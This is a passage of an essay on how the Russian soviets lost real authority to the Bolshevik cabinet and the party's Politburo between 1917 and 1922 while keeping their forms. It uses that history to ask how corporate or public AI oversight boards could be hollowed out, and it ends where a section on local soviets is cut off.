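# How the soviets lost power but kept their form, and what this suggests about AI oversight bodies

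## What the soviets were, and what it means for an oversight body to lose its power

A soviet (Russian for "council") was an assembly of deputies elected by workers, soldiers or peasants. Soviets first appeared during the strikes of 1905, returned in the revolution of 1917, and from 1918 were the official units of the Russian state. A national Congress of Soviets formally held supreme power until 1936. But within a few years of the revolution, the cabinet and then the Communist Party leadership were making the decisions, while the soviets continued to hold elections, meet and vote.

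Companies and governments have created boards, trusts, councils and agencies to review what artificial intelligence (AI) developers do, and in some cases to stop it. Like the soviets, such a body could keep its name, members and charter after others had started making the decisions. The analogy is loose in places, because the soviets claimed to govern a country, whereas an AI oversight body claims at most to check the people who run a company or an industry. Soviet history can suggest where to look for a loss of power, but it cannot show that any particular AI body has suffered one.

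### The councils of 1905 and 1917

The first soviet was a strike committee. In May 1905 about 40,000 workers, most of them in textiles, went on strike in the mill city of Ivanovo-Voznesensk. According to *The Soviets* (Anweiler, 1974), a government factory inspector suggested that each factory elect deputies to deal with the owners. The 110 deputies gave themselves four tasks: run the strike, prevent separate negotiations, keep order among the strikers and decide when work should resume. The deputies did not set out to govern, and they disbanded when the strike collapsed in July.

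The St. Petersburg soviet of October 1905 outgrew that model. About 40 people came to its first session, and two days later 226 representatives of factories, workshops and trade unions attended. When the general strike ended, the deputies kept meeting, published a newspaper and took positions on national politics. This made their council what Anweiler calls a "workers parliament". He counts 40 to 50 workers' councils across Russia by the end of that year.

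In February 1917 strikes and an army mutiny brought down the tsar, and socialist politicians in the capital, by then renamed Petrograd, revived the soviet within days. They asked for one deputy per 1,000 workers and one per army company. Since even the smallest military unit could send a deputy, soldiers held some 2,000 of nearly 3,000 seats by late March. The soviet's Executive Committee voted 13 to 8 against joining the new Provisional Government, a cabinet drawn mostly from liberal and conservative members of the old parliament, and offered it conditional support instead. In Order No. 1, the soviet told soldiers to elect committees and to obey the parliament's military commission only where its orders did not contradict the soviet's.

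Historians call the result dual power. In the standard account, which 1914-1918-online's *Dual Power* (2014) summarises, the Provisional Government had formal authority and the Petrograd Soviet controlled the troops, railways and telegraph. So the soviets began with a great deal of power and hardly any legal standing, the reverse of their later condition. But Tsuyoshi Hasegawa has suggested that the Petrograd Soviet's leaders could not be sure of their own authority, since they had no cohesive army or administration behind them, and Sarah Badcock found that the two sides worked closely together in Nizhnii Novgorod and Kazan.

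Even in these months, decisions were moving away from the full assembly. Thousands of delegates could not do regular business, so the Executive Committee took the main decisions and brought them to the plenary session for approval. At the end of March, only 7 of the committee's 42 members were workers. In April, a still smaller bureau received the right to act alone in emergencies and seek confirmation afterwards. Plenary sessions became rarer and attendance fell. Anweiler sees this as a possible root of the later concentration of power, with the large difference that in 1917 the deputies could still dismiss their executive.

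### What "All power to the soviets" promised

The Bolsheviks, the radical socialist party that Vladimir Lenin led, campaigned in 1917 under the slogan "All power to the soviets". The Russian word translated as "power" is *vlast*. *All Power to the Soviets* (Lih, 2014) explains that an effective *vlast* needs control of the armed forces, a sense of legitimacy and mission, and a social base. The Bolsheviks were therefore calling for the soviets to become the country's sovereign authority, which is much more than having influence.

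Soviet power meant different things to different people. According to the historian Alexander Rabinowitch, quoted in Historical Materialism, workers, soldiers and sailors in the Petrograd area took it to mean a democratic and purely socialist government of all the parties in the soviet, with immediate peace, reform and early elections to a Constituent Assembly. In *Lenin on Dual Power*, from April 1917, Lenin proposed a more radical kind of state, whose power came from "the direct initiative of the masses from below" and which replaced the police and army with an armed people.

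Anweiler doubts that Lenin was attached to the councils as such. He quotes Lenin's remark from the same spring, "For us the soviets have no importance as a form", and argues that the slogan was mainly a tactic for winning power through bodies that the masses already trusted. The remark is good evidence about Lenin but weaker evidence about the party at large, since Anweiler also reports that most Bolsheviks understood the slogan as a simple demand for a government answerable to the soviets.

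On paper, the Bolshevik-led rising of November 1917 gave power to the soviets. The Second Congress of Soviets proclaimed that it was taking power into its own hands and that all local power would pass to the soviets (Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, *Assumption of Soviet Power*, 1917). The next day it created a cabinet, the Council of People's Commissars, or Sovnarkom. The founding decree gave the Congress and its Central Executive Committee control over the commissars' acts and the right to recall them (Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, *Soviet of People's Commissars (Sovnarkom)*, 1917). All the first commissars were Bolsheviks (Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, *First Bolshevik Decrees*).

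### The official chain, and the party beside it

The constitution of July 1918 fixed these arrangements in law, setting out a pyramid in which each layer chose the one above. *File No. 861.00/2817*, a dispatch from Poole, the American consul in Moscow, encloses a full translation.

| Body | Who chose it | What it could formally do |
|---|---|---|
| Town or village soviet | Local electors: one deputy per 1,000 inhabitants in towns, one per 100 in villages | Hold supreme authority in its own district, while carrying out orders from above |
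| District and provincial congresses | The soviets or congresses below them | Supervise the soviets beneath them; the provincial ones could cancel decisions |
| Congress of Soviets | Town soviets (one delegate per 25,000 electors) and provincial congresses (one per 125,000 inhabitants) | Hold supreme authority, amend the basis of the constitution, ratify peace treaties |
| All-Russian Central Executive Committee (VTsIK), up to 200 members | The Congress | Exercise the Congress's authority between sessions, appoint and dismiss commissars, veto any cabinet order |
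| Sovnarkom | VTsIK | Manage the state's general affairs, issue decrees, take urgent measures at once |

Local deputies served for three months, and their electors could recall them at any time. But employers who hired labour for profit, people who lived on unearned income, private traders, clergy and former police agents could neither vote nor stand. Representation in the national Congress favoured the towns, which Anweiler reads as a deliberate counterweight to the huge peasant majority.

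The Communist Party, as the Bolsheviks called themselves from 1918, has no row in the table because it had no place in the constitution. Anweiler points out that not a single word of the text reveals the party's role, although it already had a political monopoly. The party had its own hierarchy of committees alongside the soviets, headed from 1919 by a small committee called the Politburo. The Communist members of each soviet formed a party fraction, which linked the two hierarchies, and they had to vote as the party instructed. A soviet could therefore follow every rule in the constitution and still adopt a decision that its Communist members had received from the party.

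### Four kinds of AI oversight body

The bodies that oversee AI have much narrower remits, and their formal powers differ a good deal.

A board committee consists of some of a company's directors. Its powers come from the board or the company's governing documents, and they can be strong. For example, the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board can delay or halt the release of a model. A trust is legally separate from the company and holds certain rights over it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors, so it has a say in who governs the company, which is different from a say over each product.

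An outside council brings in people who are neither directors nor employees. Most can only advise, but Meta has agreed to follow its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, though not its wider policy recommendations. A public agency gets its powers from legislation or a government order. A regulator such as the US Federal Trade Commission can investigate companies and take them to court, while an institute that tests models by voluntary agreement cannot compel anyone.

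### Formal authority, real authority and decoupling

These bodies can have the right to make a decision without controlling it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, by the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. It explains the gap between them by who has information. A superior can overrule a subordinate at any time, but a superior who knows little about the options may do worse by choosing alone, and so approves what the subordinate proposes.

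In the model the superior learns what the possible projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate learns it with probability *e*. An informed superior picks the best project and gains *B*. If only the subordinate has the information, the subordinate's favourite goes through, and the superior gains a fraction *α* of *B* on average, where *α* measures how far their interests agree. Before the cost of gathering information, the superior can therefore expect

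*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B*.

The second term covers cases where the subordinate has real authority. Suppose a review board understands one proposal in ten and the staff understand nine in ten. The board then decides 10% of the time and the staff decide 81% of the time. In the other 9%, neither understands the proposal and it does not go ahead. The board keeps its veto throughout. Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority to subordinates in this way, including overload, urgency and the division of oversight among several superiors.

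In the model, the subordinate cannot choose its superior or refuse to carry out an order, which is an important gap here. The Communist Party came to choose who sat on the soviets, and a company's management may be able to do the same with an advisory council.

Sociologists have described a similar gap in organisations. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that many organisations adopt offices and procedures because law, professional opinion or the public expects them, and because having them brings legitimacy and resources. The expected structure often fits the daily work badly, so organisations cope by "decoupling", or separating the official structure from how the work is done. Goals become vague, managers stop collecting awkward data on results, and inspections become ceremonial. Meyer and Rowan do not treat this as fraud. The participants may be acting in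 good faith, and the arrangement may even serve the organisation well in the long run, so we can infer little about anyone's motives from evidence of decoupling.

### What counts as a hollowed-out body

A hollowed-out body once had real authority to decide things and has lost it, but keeps its name, its members and its formal authority. Several other conditions look similar from outside.

Abolition is the plainest way for an oversight body to lose its power, because nobody can mistake the body for a working institution afterwards. The Bolsheviks dissolved Petrograd's elected city council in November 1917, held new elections that gave them 188 of its roughly 200 seats, and abolished it in February 1918.

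A captured oversight body still makes its own decisions, but makes them in the interest of those it should be checking. For example, a regulator that writes rules to suit the largest firms has real authority and misuses it. Capture can lead to hollowing out if members who owe their seats to those they oversee stop making decisions and only pass on instructions, but either can occur without the other.

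A body that was advisory from the start has no deciding power to lose. The parliament that Tsar Nicholas II offered in August 1905 was to be purely advisory, and he granted it the right to pass laws only after a general strike. Similarly, an advisory council doesn't lose the power to decide when a company ignores its advice, because its charter never gave it that power. It can still lose influence, which is a real but smaller loss.

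Critics use "ethics washing" to mean ethics structures that a company adopts for show, to improve its reputation or head off regulation. The charge is about why the company created the body, so the evidence for it has to come from the founding. The body's later power doesn't settle the question, because a body created sincerely can lose its power and one created for show can gain some.

### Five questions for every case

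The same five questions apply to a soviet and to an AI board. Asking only one would not be enough, because even the official answers in the 1918 constitution suggest different conclusions.

1. Who decides? Officially the Congress did, and VTsIK between sessions, but Sovnarkom could carry out urgent measures without waiting for approval.
2. Who appoints the members, and who can remove them? Villagers elected their own soviet directly. Five further rounds of selection then separated them from the cabinet, and their right of recall reached only the first.
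3. Who sets the agenda? VTsIK called the Congress into session. Sovnarkom and the government departments could bring draft decrees to VTsIK, which could also issue its own.
4. Who supplies the information? Sovnarkom had to report its orders to VTsIK, so the overseers learned about the cabinet from the cabinet. VTsIK's members also worked in the government departments or on special commissions, which may have informed them better but made some of them subordinates of the commissars they were supposed to control.
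5. Who enforces the decision? VTsIK could cancel an order or dismiss a commissar. The departments that would have had to comply, including the military one, worked under the commissars.

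## How the national soviets lost their decisions to the cabinet and the party, 1917–1922

By the end of 1922 the Communist Party's Politburo was deciding Russia's major questions, and the national soviet bodies were approving its decisions. The Congress of Soviets met too rarely to govern and left most business to its executive committee, VTsIK. The cabinet, Sovnarkom, began making laws without VTsIK within a week of the revolution. From 1919 the Politburo gradually took over the cabinet's most important business. Historians disagree about how far the Bolsheviks intended this outcome.

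### How often the national soviets met

Article Three of the 1918 constitution required VTsIK to call the Congress at least twice a year. The Congress met four times in 1918 but only once in each of the next three years.

The Congress dates below come mainly from Sablin, in *Parliaments in the Late Russian Empire, Revolutionary Russia, and the Soviet Union* (2024). The details about VTsIK come from Sablin, an official account in Soviet Russia titled *How the Soviet Government Works I* (1922), and a review by the socialist group Workers' Liberty of historian Lara Douds's archival study of Lenin's government.

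| Year | Congress of Soviets | VTsIK |
|---|---|---|
| 1918 | Third, 23–31 January; Fourth, 14–16 March; Fifth, 4–10 July; Sixth, 6–9 November | About once a fortnight until November, then every three weeks |
| 1919 | Seventh, 5–9 December | Every three weeks until mid-February, after which regular meetings stopped |
| 1920 | Eighth, 22–29 December | About a week every two months |
| 1921 | Ninth, 23–28 December | Three sessions between January and the end of April |
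| 1922 | Tenth, 23–27 December | Three sessions a year, under a new rule |

The Congress sat for about three weeks in 1918 and for five to eight days in each later year. In December 1921 it changed the law to call for one meeting a year, which was already the practice. The Bolshevik Timofei Sapronov, who presented the change, argued that frequent elections took up too much time.

The Fourth Congress met for only three days but ratified the Brest-Litovsk treaty, which took Russia out of the First World War. However, an assembly of more than a thousand people with no committees of its own depended on whoever prepared its business. Anweiler, in the chapter *The Establishment of Soviet Dictatorship*, judges that the Congress had already lost its independent political role by January 1918. The adoption of the constitution that July fits this judgement. Only one delegate spoke in the debate besides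 Yuri Steklov, the Bolshevik who presented the draft. The Congress adopted the draft unanimously and left the editing to VTsIK, whose small steering group, the Presidium, finished the text eight days later.

The Congress also favored towns. They got one delegate per 25,000 voters, while provinces got one per 125,000 inhabitants, a count that included children. If half the people in a province could vote, its delegate stood for 62,500 voters, and a town voter counted two and a half times as much as a provincial one. Town soviets also sent deputies to the provincial congresses, which gave towns a share in the provincial delegations. Anweiler traces the two ratios to 1917, when workers and peasants held separate congresses with separate rules. When a delegate from a small left-wing party objected to the inequality, Steklov replied that most people in towns were adults, so the rule gave towns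 no privilege. He would have been right only if about one in five provincial inhabitants had the vote.

### Law first, objection afterwards

On 12 November 1917, five days after the Bolsheviks took power, Lenin signed Sovnarkom's *Decree on the Right to Issue Laws* (1917). Under this decree, a commissar submitted a draft, the cabinet passed it, and it became law when the official gazette printed it or the government telegraphed it. VTsIK could "defer, modify, or annul" any decision, but decrees took effect without its consent, so members who objected had to meet and vote them down afterwards.

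The arrangement was to last until the Constituent Assembly, a parliament elected by universal suffrage, met. The Assembly held its only session on 18 January 1918, and VTsIK dissolved it within hours by a decree Lenin had written. This removed the body that was due to take over lawmaking from the cabinet, which went on making laws.

At a VTsIK meeting on 17 November 1917, the Left Socialist Revolutionaries (Left SRs), a peasant-oriented party that supported soviet power, attacked Sovnarkom's restrictions on newspapers, and some Bolsheviks joined them. According to the Central Executive Committee's *Bolshevik Debates on Censorship* (1917), they wanted to repeal the press decree and allow repression only when a tribunal appointed by VTsIK authorized it. They also objected to the cabinet issuing decrees without asking VTsIK first. Lenin replied that Sovnarkom itself had learned of one disputed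 order, issued by the military commander Muravyov, from the newspapers, and that VTsIK had since rescinded it. So VTsIK's right to annul still had practical effect at this point.

The majority replied with the Central Executive Committee's *Resolution on the Right of Sovnarkom to Issue Decrees* (1917). It allowed the cabinet to issue "decrees of immediate necessity" without first submitting them to the committee, provided that they followed the general programme of the Congress. It left the committee's powers of control and recall in place. The resolution argued that prior approval was unnecessary because different classes in "bourgeois" parliaments use the rules of procedure to obstruct each other, whereas a soviet parliament represents the working masses alone. This argument is weak because the party asking for prior approval was itself a soviet party, with voters among the peasants and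 a real disagreement with the government.

The resolution ended by regretting that the Left SRs had not joined the government, where they could have helped to draft the decrees. They joined in December and left in March 1918 in protest at the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk. During those months they could influence decrees from inside the cabinet, but this did not restore VTsIK's say over them.

VTsIK had one more chance to recover its position when its commission drafted the constitution in the spring of 1918. Sablin reports that two participants, the Bolshevik Mārtiņš Lācis and the legal scholar Georgii Gurvich, proposed replacing Sovnarkom with a council of VTsIK. Steklov opposed this because he feared it would reduce the Bolsheviks' influence. Sovnarkom survived, and Article 41 gave its urgent powers a permanent basis. The article required Sovnarkom to send decrees "of great political significance"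 to VTsIK for final approval, but a note to the article let Sovnarkom enact measures directly if they needed immediate execution.

The note named nobody to judge whether a measure was urgent, so in practice the cabinet judged for itself. It also set no deadline for approval afterwards. The drafters were more careful elsewhere. For example, VTsIK could declare war or cede territory in place of the Congress only if the Congress could not be convened.

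### VTsIK stops meeting

VTsIK had to meet to use its right to annul decrees, and in 1918 it still met and argued. But Fyodor Dan, a leader of the Mensheviks, the Bolsheviks' Marxist rivals, complained that members never got a preliminary discussion of draft laws. Another socialist critic, Solomon Lozovsky, said the most important matters were decided without them. Sablin concludes that that year's disagreements were real but never led to a decision the Bolsheviks had not approved.

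In March 1919 Valerian Osinsky, a senior Bolshevik, made similar complaints in his *Speech to the 8th CPSU(B) Congress*. He said that VTsIK's full meetings were dwindling and that members voted on prepared bills without discussing them. He attributed this partly to the civil war and partly to how quickly the Bolsheviks had had to build a state. He wanted VTsIK to sit at least twice a month, examine bills in specialised sections and approve each department's budget. The congress rejected his proposal, although Grigory Zinoviev, one of the party's leaders, conceded that very few of VTsIK's 200 members still worked among ordinary workers and peasants.

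The Menshevik leader Yuli Martov criticized the government at the Seventh Congress of Soviets that December. He said that VTsIK had not met at all in 1919, that it had not discussed or voted on any decree, and that Sovnarkom and various bodies not provided for in the constitution were making the laws. Douds, however, finds that VTsIK met every three weeks until mid-February. On either account, regular meetings had stopped by the spring. Lenin did not dispute the main point in his reply. He said that VTsIK's members were at the front and that the frequency of soviet meetings hardly mattered in wartime.

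The same Congress tried to repair the damage by requiring VTsIK to meet every two months. *Russia's Problems Before the Central Executive Committee* (Soviet Russia, 1920) reports on meetings in February and March 1920, including speeches on the economy, the fronts and the railways. But the Congress also gave formal powers to the Presidium, which, as Lenin acknowledged in his report to VTsIK that winter, had been doing VTsIK's work between meetings. The Presidium could now suspend Sovnarkom's decrees between sessions. A year later the Eighth Congress let it repeal them and issue decrees in VTsIK's name. The formal power to check the cabinet therefore grew, but it passed from a few hundred people to a much smaller group.

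An official account for foreign readers, Soviet Russia's *How the Soviet Government Works II* (1922), claims that Sovnarkom very rarely legislated on important points without going to VTsIK first. This is hard to reconcile with 1919 but may be closer to the truth for 1921, when VTsIK was meeting again. Even then, the companion article reports that three sessions early that year dealt with 700 questions. If each session lasted about a week, members got through more than thirty questions a day, which cannot have left much time for debate.

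In October 1921 a member named Larin proposed prosecuting the heads of the food commissariat for ignoring a VTsIK resolution. VTsIK passed the matter to its Presidium. In May 1922, however, VTsIK's chairman, Mikhail Kalinin, remarked that members had just developed several important laws, whereas earlier sessions had mostly issued general resolutions.

### From the cabinet to the Politburo

In its first three months Sovnarkom met on 72 of 91 days, and late in 1918 it still met about three days a week. Osinsky, a member that first winter, recalled that it then discussed the main political questions, including how to handle a conflict with the Romanian ambassador. By early 1919, he said, it was editing individual decrees and settling disputes between departments. When the Allies proposed talks on the Princes' Islands near Constantinople, the foreign commissar replied without discussion in Sovnarkom,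 and the board of the foreign commissariat read the reply in the newspapers.

Osinsky wanted to bring as many Central Committee members as possible into the cabinet, so that the party's leaders would govern through it. The party congress instead made the Politburo a permanent body, responsible for urgent decisions and answerable to the Central Committee. The congress warned party organisations not to take over the functions of state bodies, but it also demanded the party's "undivided political domination" in the soviets. It is difficult to see how a local official could have obeyed both instructions.

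The Politburo's power grew over the next three years. According to Sablin, it set the dates of the Congresses of Soviets, approved their agendas and speakers, and reviewed what the speakers planned to say. It began to meet more often towards the end of 1920, and between September 1921 and March 1922 it met on an average of 21 days a month. The staff of the party's Secretariat rose from about 30 under its first head, Yakov Sverdlov, to more than 600 by 1921. None of this required amending the constitution, which did not mention the party and still gave VTsIK the right to dismiss the commissars.

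Sovnarkom seems to have lost decisions to the Politburo in large part because the Politburo was more convenient. In Times Higher Education's *Inside Lenin's Government* (2018), the historian Sheila Fitzpatrick summarises Douds's explanation that Sovnarkom's procedures were cumbersome, so commissars, and occasionally Lenin himself, went to the Politburo for a quick decision. The commissars were party members, so a Politburo ruling bound their colleagues too. Each commissar who did this gave the others less reason to wait for the cabinet. In 1922 Osinsky described the result, saying that "the commissars fall silent" once the Politburo had issued a directive.

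Lenin had held the cabinet together until he fell ill. He chaired 42 of its 50 meetings in 1921 but took part in only 7 of 83 in 1922, and the two deputies appointed in 1921 were also too ill to help much. The cabinet always had plenty of work, however. In the six months to May 1921 it considered 395 questions, and a sub-council considered another 1,178, many of them about finance and industry. A full agenda is therefore poor evidence that a body is making the important decisions.

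At the Eleventh Party Congress in March 1922, Lenin criticised the Politburo for taking over too much of the government's daily business and called for longer, more regular VTsIK sessions. Osinsky went further and proposed making VTsIK the only legislature, with Sovnarkom as a cabinet answerable to it. The congress rejected this separation of powers but asked VTsIK to supervise the commissariats more actively.

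Leon Trotsky, who had built the Red Army, made a similar complaint to the Politburo in 1923. He argued that the Politburo should not lead the work of Sovnarkom or individual commissariats, and that decisions made after ten minutes' discussion were "like a lottery". The Politburo and the Central Committee voted down his proposals.

These complaints concerned the division of labour and did not challenge the party's supremacy. At a congress in 1920, a Bolshevik critic had brought up a clash between the Central Committee and VTsIK's Presidium over closing a newspaper. Trotsky replied that VTsIK represented the party and so had to remain under the Central Committee's control. Even Sapronov, who denounced the "dictatorship of party bureaucracy" at the same congress, accepted that the Central Committee could revoke VTsIK's resolutions.

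### Did the Bolsheviks plan it?

T. H. Rigby, in *Lenin's Government*, argued that Lenin set out to rule through the cabinet and that party bodies came to dominate only later. Douds's archival research supports Rigby. Some of the best evidence is how often the party's Central Committee met. It met three times a month in the spring of 1918, then not at all until 16 September, and only once a month at the start of 1919. A committee that did not meet for about four months during a civil war could hardly have been running the country. Osinsky's testimony also supports Rigby's view, and he was a critic with no obvious reason to flatter Lenin's cabinet.

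The meeting calendar is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because the same few people sat on several bodies and could settle matters between meetings. Sverdlov chaired VTsIK and was a leading member of the Central Committee. Douds compares his role in VTsIK to that of a parliamentary chief whip, who explains the party's line to its members and secures their votes. The constitution began with a Central Committee decision of 30 March 1918, which instructed Sverdlov to set up the drafting commission through VTsIK. On 3 July, during the long gap in the Central Committee's meetings, one of its special commissions chose between two drafts.

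Other historians see a party dictatorship as the aim from the start. Anweiler holds that by the Constituent Assembly elections in late November 1917, Lenin had decided that his party would rule alone within the soviet system. Fitzpatrick notes that many scholars consider the coalition with the Left SRs doomed because Lenin was incapable of sharing power. Douds objects that the Left SRs ended the coalition themselves, over a peace treaty that much of Lenin's party also hated. She sees the party-state as an unintended result of inexperience, short-sightedness and circumstance.

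The two sides are partly answering different questions. Rigby and Douds are most convincing on which Bolshevik body made the decisions in 1918. Records of meetings cannot show whether the Bolsheviks would have let another party make them, and on that point Steklov's reason for keeping Sovnarkom supports Anweiler. It seems possible to accept both that nobody planned the Politburo's rise and that Lenin never meant to give up power to a soviet majority. Fitzpatrick thinks Rigby and Douds both largely neglect the Red Army's role in administration. The army was the most effective administration in the country during the civil war, and after it demobilised, either the cabinet's institutions or the party's had to take over that work in the provinces.

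This dispute matters less for VTsIK because it had lost most lawmaking to the cabinet before the Politburo became a permanent body, and every member of the first cabinet was a Bolshevik.

### Why the party kept the soviets

The Bolshevik leaders said openly that the party made the main decisions, although the constitution left this out. Trotsky, in a statement that Anweiler quotes, said that the party settled all basic questions and that in any dispute "the last word lies with the party's Central Committee". He acknowledged the common charge that the party's dictatorship had replaced that of the soviets, and answered that only the party's dictatorship had made soviet rule possible. Zinoviev said that soviet rule would not have lasted three weeks without "the iron dictatorship of the Communist Party". He listed the economy, the army, education and food supply among the questions that party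 organisations decided first.

That makes it harder to see why the party kept convening the soviets. Anweiler points out that it could have ruled without them after the summer of 1918. He argues that the Bolsheviks, having taken power under the slogan "All power to the soviets", needed the soviets to give their rule a democratic basis. In early 1918 workers and peasants had regarded the soviets as their own. Most peasants later came to reject them as instruments of the party, but many opponents of the Bolsheviks kept attacking the party's dictatorship rather than the soviets themselves, and abolishing the soviets would have strengthened their case.

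This is an inference about motives, but the leadership's behaviour fits it. At the Eighth Congress in 1920, Lev Kamenev, another party leader, praised the delegates' unity on every major issue and said that no parliament in the world could match it. When the Politburo thought criticism in the soviet assemblies had gone too far, it cut passages from the published record. In December 1922 the Tenth Congress unanimously approved the plan to form the Soviet Union, after celebratory speeches but no debate.

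Sapronov came closest to stating the motive. In a letter to Lenin, written after the party relaxed its economic controls in 1921, he warned that peasants would soon demand political rights and might try to take over the soviets. He suggested "a game (if you like) of parliamentarism", in which the party would give "bearded men", meaning independent peasants, as many as three dozen of VTsIK's 300 seats. He thought these peasants would also be useful on practical matters such as farming and rural trade. To limit the risk, the Central Committee would choose a governing group to sit in VTsIK. The leadership did not carry out the plan.

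## How local soviets were brought under party control, 1918–1921

In early 1918 local soviets governed much of Russia with little interference from the centre, and several parties competed for their seats. By the end of that year Communists held nine in ten seats at provincial congresses of soviets, and a year later a party leader complained that many soviets hardly met. The party dispersed or overrode soviets it had lost, expelled its rivals from the rest, and put the remaining deputies under party orders. It later said the civil war had made these measures necessary, but some came before the large-scale fighting.

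### One district soviet in Petrograd

In January 1918 the government told the soviets to replace all the older organs of local government. Each soviet was to be "completely autonomous in local matters" as long as it followed the centre's general decrees. Some took far more autonomy than this. According to Anweiler, Siberia's council of commissars declared itself still at war with Germany and its allies after the government had made peace.

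*The Evolution of Local Soviets in Petrograd, November 1917-June 1918* (Rabinowitch, 1987) describes the soviet of the First City District, the city's most populous district. In 1917 this soviet had a part-time treasurer, who collected donations and handled less than 400 roubles a month. By January 1918 it employed a trained accountant and had a monthly budget of more than 600,000 roubles. Its investigating commission reviewed 1,102 criminal cases between mid-January and late May and sent about 500 to the new people's courts. From May the soviet also published a newspaper, which reported on food supplies, sanitation and the militia.

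The Bolsheviks led the Petrograd soviet, but the party organisation did not yet control it. Rabinowitch cites the recollections of K. I. Shelavin, who described constant friction between the party's Petrograd committee and the soviet's executive. Zinoviev, who led the soviet, reportedly said that it could not let itself "be run by various little boys", meaning the party committee. Shelavin saw the same independence in the district soviets.

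The district's workers could still hear the government's critics. At a conference of workers' and soldiers' delegates in late May and early June 1918, a senior Bolshevik official opened each debate with a thirty-minute report, and a speaker from each of the four main parties had fifteen minutes to comment. The Bolsheviks and their Left SR allies won every vote, but Rabinowitch thinks the margin often came from some forty Red Army delegates, who had to be loyal to the government as a condition of service. In partial elections in mid-June, the Bolsheviks lost their absolute majority in the district soviet, though they kept control with Left SR support.

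The newspaper closed under orders in July 1919. Anweiler reports that borough soviets disappeared from the major cities during the civil war.

### The elections of spring 1918

By the spring of 1918 many workers had turned against the government. Rosenberg (*Russian Labor and Bolshevik Power after October*, 1985) estimates that nearly 60 percent of Petrograd's industrial workforce lost their jobs between January and April, as military orders stopped and supplies ran out. The Mensheviks and the Socialist Revolutionaries (SRs), the peasant socialist party from which the Left SRs had split, gained support in elections to the city soviets. According to Rosenberg, Roy Medvedev and Vladimir Brovkin (*The Mensheviks' Political Comeback*) showed that the two parties won popular majorities in every provincial capital that held elections.

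Opposition parties that won a majority in a local soviet often did not gain control of it. *From the Power of the Soviets to the Power of the Party* (Shubin, 2019) gives examples from several towns. In Yaroslavl, voters elected 47 Mensheviks, 13 SRs and 36 Bolsheviks. Red Guards broke up the new soviet's first session on 9 April, and the authorities arrested the opposition leaders. To win the next election, the Bolsheviks took away the local railway workers' representation.

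In Sormovo, an industrial settlement near Nizhny Novgorod, the Bolsheviks and two allies found themselves in a minority in the soviet, walked out and set up a rival bureau. Lenin and Sverdlov sent an emissary to settle the matter. A meeting of deputies who supported the government then decided that power belonged to the part of the soviet that accepted "Soviet power", which was the minority. The elected majority kept its seats but could discuss only trade-union, economic and cultural questions.

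In Kostroma the Bolsheviks refused to hand power to the soviet's new majority, which they called counter-revolutionary. After a demonstration in May ended in clashes, they and the Left SRs decided that the soviet could work without the majority's deputies. The Bolsheviks had some grounds for saying that their opponents rejected soviet rule. The demonstrators had marched under the slogan "Down with Soviet power and the grain monopoly!", and in Zlatoust, where the opposition also won, the soviet gave up power and the old city council returned. But a party that had promised government by elected soviets had no obvious right to stay in office after losing an election, even to opponents of soviet rule.

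It is less clear how far these results represented the country. Shubin lists about a dozen towns where the Bolsheviks lost, but cautions that these towns, though important, did not predominate. Kontsevoy (2023), in *Party Composition of Regional Authorities in the First Year of the Soviet Era*, counted delegates at 26 provincial congresses, almost all of which met between March and early July. Bolsheviks made up 47.3 percent, Left SRs 27.8 percent and people without a party 22.2 percent. The Mensheviks, SRs and other socialists together made up 2.8 percent.

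These figures are consistent with Brovkin's finding, because he studied city soviets, while the provincial congresses also represented the countryside. Kontsevoy adds that peasants who had once elected SRs could now send the same sort of people as non-party delegates. In Yaroslavl and Nizhny Novgorod provinces, the Bolsheviks changed the election rules in their own favour. In Perm province, where the Left SRs had just over half the delegates, the Bolsheviks refused them a majority on the executive committee, and the congress never managed to form a committee.

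Rosenberg questions how political the workers' opposition was. He argues that hunger, unemployment and the struggle to keep individual factories open drove much of it, and that many workers had become indifferent to the other parties as organisations. This may help explain why the opposition never took over in Petrograd. The workers' motives matter less for explaining what happened to the soviets, since those who voted against the Bolsheviks out of hunger lost their representatives just as convinced Mensheviks did.

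### Expelling the other parties

On 14 June 1918 VTsIK expelled the Mensheviks and SRs and instructed local soviets to do the same. The Bolsheviks accused both parties of organising armed revolts with open counter-revolutionaries, and passed the measure against the votes of the Left SRs. The Czech Legion, a force of Czech and Slovak soldiers crossing Russia, had rebelled in late May, and SRs had formed an anti-Bolshevik government in Samara under its protection.

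The charge had some substance against the SRs and much less against the Mensheviks, who rejected armed struggle. Shubin also points out that the Bolsheviks began preparing the expulsion in the first days of June, before the Samara government existed. He therefore attributes the decision to the general conditions of civil war rather than to anything the two parties had done. Martov, the Menshevik leader, wrote two days later that the expulsion only generalised what had been happening for months. He said that workers had demanded new elections and that where the opposition won, armed men dispersed the soviet or the Bolsheviks expelled the opposition.

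Some Bolsheviks agreed that the decision damaged the soviets. Pyotr Smidovich, a party leader in Moscow, told a city party conference that free re-election had always been the soviets' distinguishing feature. He predicted that the expelled socialists would return as non-party deputies, but that the resulting body would no longer be a soviet.

The Left SRs lost their place three weeks later. They had about a third of the delegates at the Fifth Congress of Soviets, which opened on 4 July, and were still strong in many rural districts. On 6 July two of them assassinated the German ambassador, and a rising in Moscow failed. The Bolsheviks arrested most of the Left SR delegates. The Congress then barred from the soviets any Left SR groups connected with the attack, and VTsIK confirmed the ban on 15 July. Apart from some small tolerated groups, the Bolsheviks were now the only legal party.

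Anweiler gives official figures for the party membership of delegates before and after that summer:

| Congresses of soviets | Period | Communists | Other parties | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District | First half of 1918 | 48.4% | 19.5% | 32.1% |
| District | Second half of 1918 | 72.8% | 8.9% | 18.3% |
| Provincial | Mid-1918 | 52.4% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Provincial | After the summer | 90.3% | 4.0% | 5.7% |

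If Kontsevoy's newer count is right, the Bolsheviks did not have a majority of provincial delegates before the expulsions. The later figures are weak evidence of public opinion, since most voters could no longer choose another party.

The ban was intermittent. VTsIK readmitted the Mensheviks on 30 November 1918, after they had dropped their demand for the Constituent Assembly, though arrests and harassment continued. In 1920 they still won 46 seats in the Moscow soviet, 120 in Ekaterinoslav and 205 in Kharkov. Anweiler believes that in free elections at the end of the civil war the Mensheviks would have won more seats than the Bolsheviks. Nobody can test that, but he notes that Bolshevik leaders admitted most workers opposed them.

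### Making the majority safe

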